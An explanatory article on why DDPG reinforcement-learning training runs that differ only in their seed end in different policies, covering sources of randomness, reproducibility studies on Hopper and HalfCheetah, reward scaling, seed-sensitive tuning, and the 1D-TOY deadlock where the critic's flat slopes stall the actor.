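# Why repeated DDPG training runs end in different policies

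## How DDPG learns and where chance enters a run

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for tasks whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the torques at a robot's joints. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced it in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) and tested it on more than twenty simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to driving a racing car. DDPG starts from neural networks with random weights and improves them by trial and error. If a researcher runs the same program twice on the same task and changes only the seed, the number that starts its random number generators, the two runs generally end in different controllers, often of very different quality.

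The original DDPG experiments already showed signs of this variation between runs. On a two-legged walking task, the average score over five runs was 0.705 and the best was 1.573, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the physics scores 1. In the racing game, some runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others failed to produce a sensible one.

### A simulated walker

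Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, without examples of correct behaviour. Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, one of the standard tasks in a widely used library of test environments, shows what that involves. The walker is a flat figure with two legs and seven body parts, and the goal is to make it walk to the right. (The walker of 2015 was a different build of the same idea.)

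At every step the controller receives the *state*, here 17 numbers: eight for the height and lean of the torso and the angles of the six joints, and nine for velocities. It outputs an *action*, which is six torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a *reward*:

reward = 1 for staying up + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

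An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. It ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or leans by more than one radian.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. DDPG trains on a discounted version, in which a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ. Lillicrap and colleagues set this *discount factor* γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead (less than a second of walking) counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent.

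A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. In DDPG a neural network called the *actor*, written μ, computes it, and the policy is deterministic: the same state always gets the same six torques. The *Q-value* of an action a in a state s is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the walker takes that action now and follows the policy from then on. Q-values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

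Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′)) ]

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The value of the torques applied at this step is r plus the discounted value of continuing from s′.

If there were only a few possible actions, a program could estimate the Q-value of each and choose the highest. But six continuous torques have infinitely many combinations. Even three settings per joint give 729 combinations, and three settings are far too coarse for walking. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* says that searching the continuous range afresh at every step would be "a painfully expensive subroutine". DDPG avoids the search by training the actor to output a good action directly. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the Q-values, and DDPG uses these estimates to determine which way to change the actor.

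### From a theorem to an algorithm

*Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever et al., 2014), published a year before DDPG, proved that the return has a gradient with respect to a deterministic policy's weights. Researchers had believed that this gradient either did not exist or required a model of the environment. The gradient equals the slope of the Q-value in the action, multiplied by the slope of the action in the weights, averaged over the states that the policy visits. For a policy that chooses actions at random, the corresponding formula also averages over actions, which can take many more samples when the policy controls many joints. The paper also showed how to learn about a deterministic policy while acting according to a noisier one. The noise helps because a policy that always takes the same action in a given state may never discover a better action.

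"Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms" reports experiments that mostly used simple function approximators. The hardest task was controlling a simulated octopus arm with 20 action dimensions. The policy was a network with only eight hidden units, and all ten training runs reached a good solution. So a deterministic policy gradient does not by itself make runs end with very different results.

The 2014 paper warns, however, that updates based on an approximate critic instead of the true Q-values may not improve the policy unless the critic has a special "compatible" form. It also warns that the version that learns from a noisier policy's data drops a term from the gradient, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as hard to estimate.

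Lillicrap and colleagues kept the update but dropped the compatible critic. Their networks had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, with about 130,000 weights, and they acknowledged that such networks remove any guarantee of convergence. They still made the method work on hard tasks, using a replay buffer and target networks taken from DQN, an earlier algorithm that learned to play Atari games. They also added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a network's layers so that values in metres and metres per second end up in similar ranges. Without target networks, learning was very poor on many of the tasks.

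### One step of training

Before training, DDPG draws random weights for the actor μ and the critic Q. It copies these two networks to create the *target networks* μ′ and Q′, then repeats the following steps.

1. Feed the current state s to the actor, add *exploration noise* to the six torques, and apply the resulting action a.
2. Store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the *replay buffer*, which holds the last million transitions.
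3. Draw a batch of 64 transitions at random from the buffer.
4. For each transition in the batch, compute a target: y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′)). If the walker fell on that step, there is no future to add and y = r.
5. Adjust the critic's weights to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a))² over the batch.
6. Adjust the actor's weights θ in the direction given by the average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇θμ(s), with the first slope taken at the actor's own action, a = μ(s).
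7. Move each target network slightly towards the network it copies: new copy = τ × network + (1 − τ) × old copy, with τ = 0.001.

The copies are needed because of step 4, where the critic learns from targets that contain a critic's estimate. If the same network supplied both, every correction would also shift the target, and the values could diverge. With a slowly updated copy, the targets change only slightly with each update. At τ = 0.001, the copy takes about 700 updates to close half the distance to a network whose weights are fixed.

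Step 6 is the deterministic policy gradient. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in some mid-stride state the critic's estimate rises by 2 for each unit of extra knee torque, and that the knee torque rises by 0.1 for each unit of some weight in the actor. Multiplying the two gives a rise of 0.2 in the estimate for each unit of the weight, so the update increases the weight. The full calculation adds up these products over the six torques and averages them over the 64 states.

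The actor learns only from the critic's slope at the actions the actor currently outputs, not directly from rewards. Two critics can predict almost the same values at those actions but slope in different directions, and so change their actors in different ways. Errors in the critic therefore matter a great deal, and TD3, a 2018 successor to DDPG, is largely an attempt to limit them.

The seed matters in the long run because training is a *non-convex* optimisation problem. When the goal is to maximise a value, a convex problem is like a landscape with a single hill, where going uphill from any starting point leads to the greatest height. A non-convex landscape may have many hills, ridges and level stretches. A program that follows only the local slope may therefore stop at a local optimum, a point better than all points near it but possibly worse than one farther away. Which optimum it reaches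 depends on where it starts and on random variation in its steps. Murphy notes that gradient-based policy methods can get stuck in poor local optima. DDPG has a further difficulty because the actor climbs the critic's estimate of the landscape while that estimate is still changing. Silver and colleagues saw this problem in NFQCA, an older method that also trained a neural actor on a neural critic. They found it unclear how the critic's local optima would interact with the actor's updates.

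### Where the random numbers go

The word "deterministic" in DDPG describes the policy. Training is full of chance, which enters at five places.

- **Initial weights.** Lillicrap and colleagues drew the last layer's weights from the narrow range ±0.003, so that the first torques would be close to zero, and the hidden layers' weights from wider ranges. Two seeds thus begin with walkers that do almost the same thing, which is next to nothing, but with networks that will respond differently to training.
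- **Exploration noise.** The original noise was correlated in time, so that a push in one direction lasts for several steps and a body with momentum actually goes somewhere. OpenAI prefers independent Gaussian noise, which is simpler and works as well, and its version of DDPG also begins with 10,000 steps of entirely random actions.
- **Starting states.** Gymnasium adds a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to every position and velocity of the walker at the start of each episode.
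- **Batch sampling.** Two runs with identical buffers would still draw different sets of 64 transitions and take different steps.
- **Hardware.** Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A graphics processor (GPU) performs many additions at once, and by default their order can change from one run to the next.

The seed controls the first four sources of chance if the programmer uses it to seed every random number generator, but it does not control the rounding.

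### How a small difference grows

Most of these disturbances are tiny, and in other kinds of machine learning they often have little effect. A different seed may change the order in which an image classifier receives its training photographs, but the photographs stay the same. The walker, however, has to produce its own data. If one run's actor outputs a slightly larger hip torque than another's, the foot lands a moment later, the torso leans a little further, and the run stores transitions that the other run never will. Its critic then fits different data and acquires different slopes. Those slopes change the actor, which then collects data that differ still more. A changed actor also alters the critic without any new data, because the critic's target includes the action of the actor's copy, even on old transitions.

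Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) call this the cascading effect and measured it in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used DQN, not DDPG, on the Atari game Breakout. They gave each source of chance its own seed and made the GPU's calculations reproducible. Then they let one source vary at a time and trained five networks for 20 million steps in each condition. They scored each network over 100 episodes with its random actions switched off. The relative spread in the table is the standard deviation of the five runs' scores divided by their mean. The last column uses each run's score at its best point in training.

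| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Relative spread at the end | Relative spread at each run's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPU rounding | 126.5 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| Batch sampling | 132.8 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 37.7% | 26.0% |

The five runs in the GPU row began with the same weights and used the same random numbers throughout. Their experiences were essentially the same for tens of thousands of steps, and rounding errors alone made them diverge. Whichever source of variation was left uncontrolled, the spread between runs was small early in training and grew later, as one would expect if the training loop amplifies differences.

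The ranking of the sources is much less reliable. Each condition had only five runs, and batch sampling ranks last among the single sources on one measure but near the middle on the other, because one of its networks briefly performed exceptionally well. The experiment found no statistically significant difference between initial weights and exploration. The last row also changes the game, which now repeats the previous action a quarter of the time and is clearly harder. The proportions may not carry over to DDPG on a walker, where the noise consists of continuous pushes and the actor is a separate network. However, the loop has the same parts in both algorithms.

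### Repeatable is not the same as reliable

With every source of randomness fixed, Nagarajan and colleagues got five identical learning curves, and they checked that the networks' weights matched at intervals throughout training. Such exact repetition is useful for finding a bug or verifying a published result, but it doesn't show how well the method would do under another seed. Had they reported only the deterministic condition, readers would have seen a score of 146.7 with no spread, which is 35 per cent above the average they obtained when the initial weights varied.

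Using the same seed does not guarantee the same run on a different machine. When the same deterministic program ran on two computers with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions, the learning curves overlapped at the very beginning and then separated.

A recent test with a simulated quadrotor shows the same contrast. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tried to remove a source of chance specific to robotics software. Usually the learning program and the Gazebo simulator exchange messages through separate software with varying delays, so an action may arrive several physics steps late. Their framework runs both in a single process and applies each action at the next physics update. They trained a hovering policy ten times with PPO, which, unlike DDPG, learns from fresh data and keeps no replay buffer. Five runs with the same seed gave identical checkpoints throughout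 training and the same final return, 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7 per cent of the mean, although the seed of the simulated environment stayed the same.

The 7 per cent figure is not necessarily typical, because hovering is a modest task and the experiment held part of the randomness constant. The comparison shows that results still depend on the seed even when the simulator is perfectly repeatable. Fixing the seed selects one outcome from the range that the method can produce, and the width of that range depends on the method and the task.

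### Weights, policy and return

Two finished runs can differ in their weights, in the policies those weights define, or in the returns those policies achieve. A difference in one does not necessarily lead to a difference in the next.

Swapping any two hidden units in the same layer of the actor, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the torques the network outputs in any state. A network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units has more than 10¹⁴⁸⁰ such rearrangements. Two actors can therefore look unrelated when compared weight by weight and still be the same policy.

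This symmetry also shows that the problem is non-convex. Swapping two units in a well-trained actor gives an equally good network with different weights. If the problem were convex, the network halfway between these two would be at least as good. But its two units are identical, so it effectively has one unit fewer and will generally walk worse.

Policies can also differ with little or no effect on the return. Some actors disagree only in states the walker never reaches. Others produce visibly different gaits, such as a long, slow stride and a quick shuffle. At the same speed, these two earn nearly the same return, because the reward depends only on speed, staying upright and effort, and the effort penalty is small. Even with all six torques at their limits on every step, the penalty totals 6 points over a full episode, compared with 1,000 points for staying upright.

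The behaviours can differ even more than that. A walker that stands still for the whole episode collects about 1,000 points. One that moves at two metres per second from the first step collects 3 points per step, minus a small penalty for effort, so it also collects about 1,000 if it falls after 333 steps. However, DDPG tries to increase the discounted return, which with γ = 0.99 is about 100 from the start for the walker that stands still and about 289 for the one that falls.

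## Repeated runs on HalfCheetah and Hopper with only the seed changed

By 2017 researchers routinely used DDPG as a baseline for judging new methods, but they disagreed on how well it worked. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged body that must hop forward without falling, one paper reported an average return of 267 for DDPG, while two others reported best averages of 2,604 and 3,296. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) compared these figures in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* and looked for reasons for the gap. The papers had used different measures and lengths of training, which explains some of it, but they had also used different settings, code and, inevitably, seeds.

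Islam and colleagues trained DDPG and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learns from fresh data and limits how far one update can change the policy. They used Hopper, which has three joints, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six. An episode ends as soon as Hopper falls, but HalfCheetah's episodes run for the full 1,000 steps even if it tumbles. For each hyperparameter, they tried a few common values, with five runs per value and everything else at a default. Then they combined the best values and trained each algorithm ten more times, changing only the seed.

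### Two averages from ten runs of one program

The researchers randomly divided the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. All ten runs used the same program and settings and differed only in their seeds. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two average curves were still far apart. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would allow, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. For TRPO on Hopper, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

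Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) presented the HalfCheetah result again, with the same two numbers, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, and their version became well known. Its pair of curves shows TRPO, not DDPG. Both papers also plotted the split for DDPG on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but without a test statistic. Islam and colleagues concluded that even well-tuned DDPG could not give stable results on either.

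A p-value of 0.0016 means that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 600 comparisons. Only the seed differed between these runs, so the gap did come from chance. Either the split was unlucky or the p-value is too low. It may well be too low, because the test covered entire training curves, and a run that is ahead at one point of its curve is usually still ahead at the next. The papers also show only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. The experiment therefore establishes that five-run averages can mislead, but it gives little idea of how often they do.

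Five runs was nonetheless a normal number at the time. Henderson and colleagues checked seven papers in the field and found none that averaged more than nine runs. Two of the seven reported only their best few runs. Islam and colleagues pointed out that several codebases, including one they used, contained code for finding the best seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated an experiment from the paper that introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), an alternative to DDPG, and came closer to the published curves when it averaged only the best five of 30 seeds. This does not prove that anyone picked seeds for the original paper.

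### How widely DDPG's scores spread

Henderson and colleagues trained DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR, another method that limits the size of its updates. They ran each setting once with each of the same five seeds. They scored the architecture experiments by the average return over the last 100 episodes, after two million steps of training. The table gives DDPG's scores with three sizes of actor in three public programs: OpenAI Baselines, rllab, and rllab++, an offshoot of rllab. A 64–64 actor has two hidden layers of 64 units each.

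| Body and actor | OpenAI Baselines | rllab++ | rllab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 64–64 | 1,632 ± 459 | 593 ± 155 | 749 ± 271 |
| Hopper, 100–50–25 | 2,142 ± 436 | 501 ± 129 | 629 ± 138 |
| Hopper, 400–300 | 1,419 ± 313 | 600 ± 126 | 506 ± 208 |
| HalfCheetah, 64–64 | 4,198 ± 606 | 2,771 ± 535 | 1,573 ± 385 |
| HalfCheetah, 100–50–25 | 5,600 ± 601 | 1,638 ± 624 | 1,224 ± 553 |
| HalfCheetah, 400–300 | 5,579 ± 354 | 2,845 ± 589 | 850 ± 41 |

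The figure after each ± is the standard error, an estimate of how far a five-run average is likely to fall from the average of very many runs. Multiplying it by the square root of five gives the standard deviation of single runs. For the default actor on Hopper in OpenAI Baselines, this is about 1,030 points around a mean of 1,632, so two ordinary runs might score 600 and 2,650.

The choice of actor makes little difference on Hopper compared with a spread of that size. In OpenAI Baselines, the three-layer actor beat the default by 510 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 630. The choice of program matters much more. With the three-layer actor and the same listed settings, OpenAI Baselines averaged 2,142 and rllab++ averaged 501, a gap of more than three standard errors.

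The effect of a setting also depends on the code. On HalfCheetah, the 64–64 actor has the highest score of the three in rllab but the lowest in OpenAI Baselines. With five runs per entry, neither ranking is secure, but the table gives no evidence that a good setting in one program is also good in another.

Changing the critic's size had even less effect on Hopper in OpenAI Baselines, where the three averages ran from 1,419 to 1,632. In rllab, a 400–300 critic averaged 1,208 ± 423 and a 64–64 critic 394 ± 144, less than two standard errors apart. Going by the paper's description of its defaults, the same 64–64 critic in OpenAI Baselines has two scores on Hopper, 1,632 in the comparison of sizes and 852 in the comparison of activation functions (the simple function that each hidden unit applies to its input). Similarly, the default pair of networks in rllab scores 749 where the actor varies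 and 394 where the critic varies. These discrepancies may come from separate batches of runs, an unlisted difference in settings or a mistake. Since apparently identical networks differ this much, it would be unwise to attribute a twofold difference elsewhere in these results to the shape of a network.

How much scores vary between seeds depends on the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues computed 95 per cent confidence intervals by resampling the five scores many times. On Hopper the interval was 607 to 2,370 for DDPG and 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO, about an eighth as wide. On the two-legged walker ACKTR's average was 44 per cent higher than DDPG's, but the interval for that difference was −81 to +112 per cent, so five runs could not show which algorithm was better.

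Henderson and colleagues also saw DDPG on Hopper settle at roughly 1,000 points, which the hopper earns just by staying upright, like the walker that stands still.

Islam and colleagues found that DDPG's learning rates (the sizes of the actor's and critic's update steps), batch size and actor architecture mattered more on HalfCheetah than on Hopper. On HalfCheetah a batch of 128 transitions clearly beat 32 or 64, while on Hopper all three did about equally well. They suggested that Hopper is harder to tune because it fails so abruptly, which adds variation from outside the algorithm. These settings may still matter on Hopper, though, because when runs with identical settings differ by a thousand points or more, five runs per value will miss all but the largest effects.

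### Why the size of the rewards matters

Several users of DDPG had reported that multiplying every reward by 0.1 before training helped. This is surprising, because the scaling reduces every policy's return by the same factor and so doesn't change which policy is best.

The critic's outputs, however, have to match the size of the returns. A cheetah that earns 5 points per step has Q-values near 500 when γ = 0.99, whereas a new critic typically outputs values near zero. With a reward scale of 0.1, the critic only has to reach 50. DDPG programs commonly use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the weights move at roughly the same speed whatever the units of the reward. Larger Q-values therefore tend to take more updates to reach, and until then the actor follows the slopes of an inaccurate critic.

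Wu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *ANS*, explained why scaling the rewards differs from changing the learning rate. The critic's update is proportional to its error, the estimate minus the target. Changing the learning rate changes the size of each update but not its direction. Scaling the rewards moves the target but not the estimate, so the error can change sign. For example, an estimate of 80 is too low for a target of 500 but too high for a target of 50. Scaling has almost no effect on the actor's own update, because it multiplies the critic's slopes by a factor that Adam then divides out.

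Very small rewards can cause a different problem, in which some of the critic's units stop learning. Many critics use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. Smaller targets push the outputs of these units down. A unit whose input becomes negative for every state receives no gradient and may stop learning for a long time. Wu and colleagues saw more of these inactive units at a reward scale of 0.5 than at larger scales in A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. Reward scale had a much weaker influence on DDPG in their experiments.

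Some versions of DDPG, including the one Henderson and colleagues used, also penalise large weights in the critic. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (2018) notes that this penalty can be negligible or outweigh the critic's prediction error, depending on the size of the rewards. If rewards are scaled down to a tenth of their size and the critic fits them just as well in relative terms, its squared errors are 100 times smaller, but its hidden-layer weights, and the penalty on them, can be as large as before.

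These mechanisms explain why the scale can matter but not which scale is best, and experiments have given conflicting results. Earlier papers had favoured 0.1, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah with no scaling at all. In Henderson and colleagues' runs, DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah at scales below 0.01, while a scale of 1 or 10 often worked well on both HalfCheetah and Hopper. The pattern changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer of a network. Layer normalisation does not change the task, so this is what one would expect if the trouble lies in how the networks handle large and small numbers.

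### Choosing settings on a few seeds

Researchers can publish their settings and code for others to copy, but a lucky seed is of little use to anyone else because it may not give the same run on another computer. The effects of settings and code are hard to separate from luck because researchers choose settings by comparing scores, and luck affects every score.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN 250 times on a simple pole-balancing task with one fixed group of settings. About 70 per cent of the runs scored around 20 and the other 30 per cent around 250, for an average of roughly 89. If a researcher tried 48 settings that all performed like this one, with three runs each, at least one setting would almost certainly have two or more high-scoring runs, and so an average of 173 or higher.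 There is a 73 per cent chance that some setting would have three high-scoring runs and an average of 250. The researcher would then report a tuned score two or three times as high as the setting would average on new seeds.

Patterson and colleagues also measured how often such errors change a paper's conclusion. They ran DQN and three other algorithms, but not DDPG, 250 times per setting on six small tasks and treated the resulting rankings as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from those runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 7 to 54 per cent of the simulated papers, depending on the task. With 30 runs, it was still wrong 22 per cent of the time on one task. It took 100 runs for the errors to almost disappear.

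Tuned settings can also work better on the seeds used to choose them than on new ones. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned PPO on a task in which lower scores are better. With a single tuning seed, one automatic tuner found settings that averaged 71 on that seed and 341 on ten new ones. Settings found by random search averaged 78 on the tuning seed and 137 on new seeds. Using three tuning seeds lowered random search's score on new seeds to 99, but the first tuner did even worse on new seeds when it used five. Eimer and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for tuning and final testing.

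Too little tuning has also lowered DDPG's reported scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, over 30 runs on HalfCheetah, a tuned DDPG did far better than the paper introducing SAC had indicated and was competitive with SAC. A published baseline score therefore depends partly on how much researchers tuned a method they hoped to beat.

Exploration noise is probably the best-tested DDPG setting. Patterson and colleagues compared the original time-correlated noise with independent Gaussian noise on 28 tasks. They tried 36 settings with three runs per task, then ran the chosen setting 30 times on each task, and found no meaningful difference overall. Correlated noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, but by a large margin only on a running walker, so testing on that task alone would have made it look like the better choice.

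### Newer programs for the same algorithms

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of Islam and colleagues' 2017 DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah with a newer library, Stable Baselines3. A batch size of 128 was again best. The 400–300 network lost its advantage and did no better than one with two layers of 100 (the 2017 text lists two layers of 64, so the match may not be exact). None of the three reward scales beat another, whereas in 2017 one had been clearly best.

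Hundal and colleagues attribute the two reversed results to the change of program. That is plausible because the older programs differed so much, but both studies had only five runs per setting, so the seeds alone could have produced either reversal. Separating the two explanations would require many runs of both programs side by side.

They did compare PPO side by side across five libraries, with matched settings on 56 Atari games. Three libraries outscored a professional human tester in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent. Even the top three differed significantly on nine games. On three of those nine, the difference disappeared once all of them used the same maximum episode length.

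*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, extends the comparison to simulated bodies, covering PPO, SAC and TD3 in three libraries, on eight tasks with five seeds each. It does not include DDPG, so its TD3 results are the closest evidence. By default, TD3 in Stable Baselines3 adds no exploration noise and starts learning after 100 steps, while the other two libraries add noise and wait for 25,000 steps.

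With the original papers' settings, 39 per cent of the thesis's results across the three algorithms matched the published ones, 31 per cent were worse and 30 per cent were better. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because the comparison did not account for the spread in the published results and used a newer version of the simulator. The three libraries mostly ranked the algorithms in the same order when they shared settings, but the order arguably changed in half of the experiments when each library used its own defaults. Janssens did not test the code differences one at a time, so it is still unclear which of them matter.

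## A one-dimensional task that DDPG sometimes fails

Runs on Hopper or HalfCheetah are so complex that it is hard to say why a particular seed ended badly. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) built 1D-TOY, a task small enough that they could trace the causes of a failed run step by step.

The state is the position s of a point on a line from 0 to 1, and every episode starts at s = 0. The action a is a move of at most 0.1 in either direction. The new position is s + a, except that the point stops at the ends of the line. If s + a is below 0, the reward is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the reward is 0, and an episode without a reward stops after 50 steps.

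Any leftward move from the start, however small, therefore succeeds immediately. An actor only has to output a negative number at s = 0 to solve the task.

### Ten thousand seeds

With Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, the time-correlated exploration noise used in the original DDPG, 94 per cent of 10,000 seeds succeeded. Each noise value is the previous one moved part of the way back to zero, plus a new random term. The process restarts at zero in every episode, so it adds little noise to the first few actions, which matter most on 1D-TOY.

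Matheron and colleagues therefore switched to a type of noise that reliably finds the reward. On 10 per cent of steps, a random action replaces the actor's. Half of these random actions go left, so every episode has at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching the reward on its first move, whatever the actor's policy. About 1 per cent of seeds still had no successful policy after 100,000 steps.

All the failed runs ended with the same policy, a saturated actor that outputs 0.1 in every position and so always moves right. These runs did have rewarded examples to learn from. In a 50-step episode, one step in 50 is a first step. A tenth of first steps are random, and half of those go left, so at least one transition in 1,000 is rewarded. After each episode, the program made one update per step with batches of 100, so it sampled 5,000 transitions after a losing episode, of which about six on average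 were rewarded.

The runs differed in when they first received a reward. In 63 per cent of them, the first reward came within 50 steps, and all of these runs succeeded. The success rate was 96 per cent among runs that first received a reward later, and 87 per cent among runs that had received none in the first 1,600 steps.

This program does not train until the first episode is over, so a run that wins in its first 50 steps has a reward in its buffer before either network has changed. At that point, the rewarded transition is also at least one in 50 of those in the buffer, rather than one in 1,000.

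A late first reward is probably partly a cause of failure and partly a sign that the actor has already gone wrong. A run whose actor has already turned left at the start finds the reward immediately, so the late group consists mostly of runs whose actors were heading right. Even those runs have a 5 per cent chance of finding the reward in each episode, so no more than about a fifth of them should go 1,600 steps without one.

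### Drift without reward

The actor's policy changes before the first reward, which may seem odd. DDPG's networks start with outputs close to zero, and a buffer without rewards gives no basis for preferring one action over another.

Matheron and colleagues tested this with a variant of the task that has no rewards and in which episodes never end early. They trained DDPG with ten seeds on randomly chosen states and actions. The critic's values oscillated briefly and then settled. The actors quickly saturated, some at 0.1 and others at −0.1. This took about as many steps as the early period that determines success on 1D-TOY.

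The likely reason is that a new critic's estimates are close to zero, but its random weights make them vary slightly with the action. The actor follows these slight slopes, and with Adam it moves almost as fast as it would on a steep slope. The critic's largest value can also rise for a while without any reward, because an update that raises the estimate at one point also raises it at others. By the time the critic has levelled out, the actor's output is already at one end of its range.

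On 1D-TOY an actor that drifts left has solved the task by luck. About half of them drift right.

### The deadlock

Suppose the actor now outputs 0.1 everywhere. Left to itself, it never earns a reward. The Q-value of an action, which assumes that this actor takes over afterwards, is therefore 1 if the action wins on the spot and 0 otherwise:

Q(s, a) = 1 if s + a < 0, and 0 if not

At s = 0.05, for example, a move of −0.08 earns the reward and has a value of 1. A move of −0.02 takes the point to 0.03. One more move left would earn the reward, but the actor moves right from there, so the value of the −0.02 move is 0. If the actor always moved left, that move would be worth γ, which is usually 0.99.

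This Q-value is piecewise constant in the action, with a jump between two flat stretches. Once the critic has learned it, neither the actor update nor the critic update changes anything.

- **The critic.** For a winning move the target is the reward, 1, which the critic already outputs. For any other move the target is 0 + γQ(s′, 0.1). The next position s′ is at least 0, so moving right from it does not win, and the target is 0. The critic already outputs that too. Its error is zero on every possible transition.
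- **The actor.** At a = 0.1, where the actor's update takes the critic's slope, the critic is level, so the update is zero.

The critic has correctly learned that leftward moves are rewarded. However, the actor's update uses the critic only at the action 0.1, and at s = 0 the leftward moves begin half the action range away from that point.

This also explains why better data does not help. After 20,000 steps, Matheron and colleagues replaced the policy that collected the data with the optimal one, so that every new episode was one rewarded step, but the stuck runs did not recover. Each new transition has s = 0, a leftward action and a reward of 1. The critic already predicts that reward, so its update is zero. The actor's update uses only the state from a stored transition, not the action or the reward, and it is also zero because the critic's slope at a = 0.1 is still zero. Both updates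 are zero for every transition in the buffer, so no way of selecting transitions could change the result.

### Why most runs escape

Taken literally, the argument implies that every run whose actor drifts right will fail, which would be about half of all runs. In fact 1 per cent of runs fail, so about 49 in 50 of those that drift right still succeed.

Runs can escape this failure because the critic is a neural network, which cannot represent a sudden jump in value. It approximates the jump with a slope, and if the slope extends to the actor's current action, the actor can follow it upward. Matheron and colleagues report seeing this most often. But the critic also trains on the losing moves, whose correct value is 0, and this gradually flattens the bottom of the slope. The outcome depends on whether the actor starts moving up the slope before then. The seed matters here too, because it determines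 the critic's shape when the first reward arrives.

The failed runs do not quite match the theory either. When Matheron and colleagues magnified the critic from one of them, they found small bumps rather than a flat surface, including a pronounced local maximum at the actor's action and a valley between that action and the winning moves. The actor was stuck at this maximum, which existed only because the network was approximating a step. Networks often overshoot on either side of a jump they cannot reproduce.

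*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) reports similar irregularities on an even smaller task. The task has one state and actions from −1 to 1, and only actions in a narrow interval around 0.5 earn a reward. DDPG's critic varied irregularly across the action range, and its slopes did not reliably point toward the rewarded interval.

Saturation may make the problem worse. Near the limits of the action range, the actor's own slope is also close to zero, so the actor changes slowly even when the critic's slope is not zero. The proof of the deadlock does not depend on saturation, because a zero slope in the critic is enough to stop the actor from changing.

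### The general result

Matheron and colleagues proved that the flatness is not peculiar to 1D-TOY. Take any task with deterministic dynamics in which a reward ends the episode and can have only finitely many values. Under any deterministic policy, an action then leads either to no reward at all or to a reward r after some whole number N of further steps. Its Q-value is 0 or γᴺr. A function that rose smoothly from one value to another would have to pass through all the values between them, and most of those are not of this form. So wherever the Q-value has a slope, that slope is zero. (The laborious part of the proof concerns points where the Q-value is 0, because the possible values crowd together there and could imitate a ramp.)

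The theorem covers good policies as well as bad ones. For the actor that always moves left on 1D-TOY, the Q-values at s = 0.05 are piecewise constant in the action. Moves that earn the reward immediately are worth 1, moves that leave one step to go are worth 0.99, and moves that leave two are worth about 0.98. Within each group, the gradient with respect to the action is zero. A fully converged critic would therefore stop any policy from changing, and how well a run ends depends on how good its policy is when that happens. DDPG can learn such tasks only while its critic is still inaccurate or smooths the jumps between these values.

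The theorem implies a deadlock only under further assumptions. The critic has to reach the Q-values of the current policy faster than the policy changes. Matheron and colleagues assume that it does, since no theorem guarantees this for neural networks, though they saw no exception in their runs. The proofs also leave out the target networks and treat the actor and critic as exact functions. The argument still holds when rewards do not end the episode, provided the actor never earns any. TD3's updates have the same form, so Matheron and colleagues think it could fail in the same way.

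### Two more familiar explanations

Every failed run on 1D-TOY had found the reward many times, and no stuck run recovered after the switch to the optimal policy made exploration perfect. Poor exploration therefore doesn't explain these failures. It is the usual explanation when rewards are *sparse*, meaning zero on almost every step, because a program that never finds the reward cannot learn from it.

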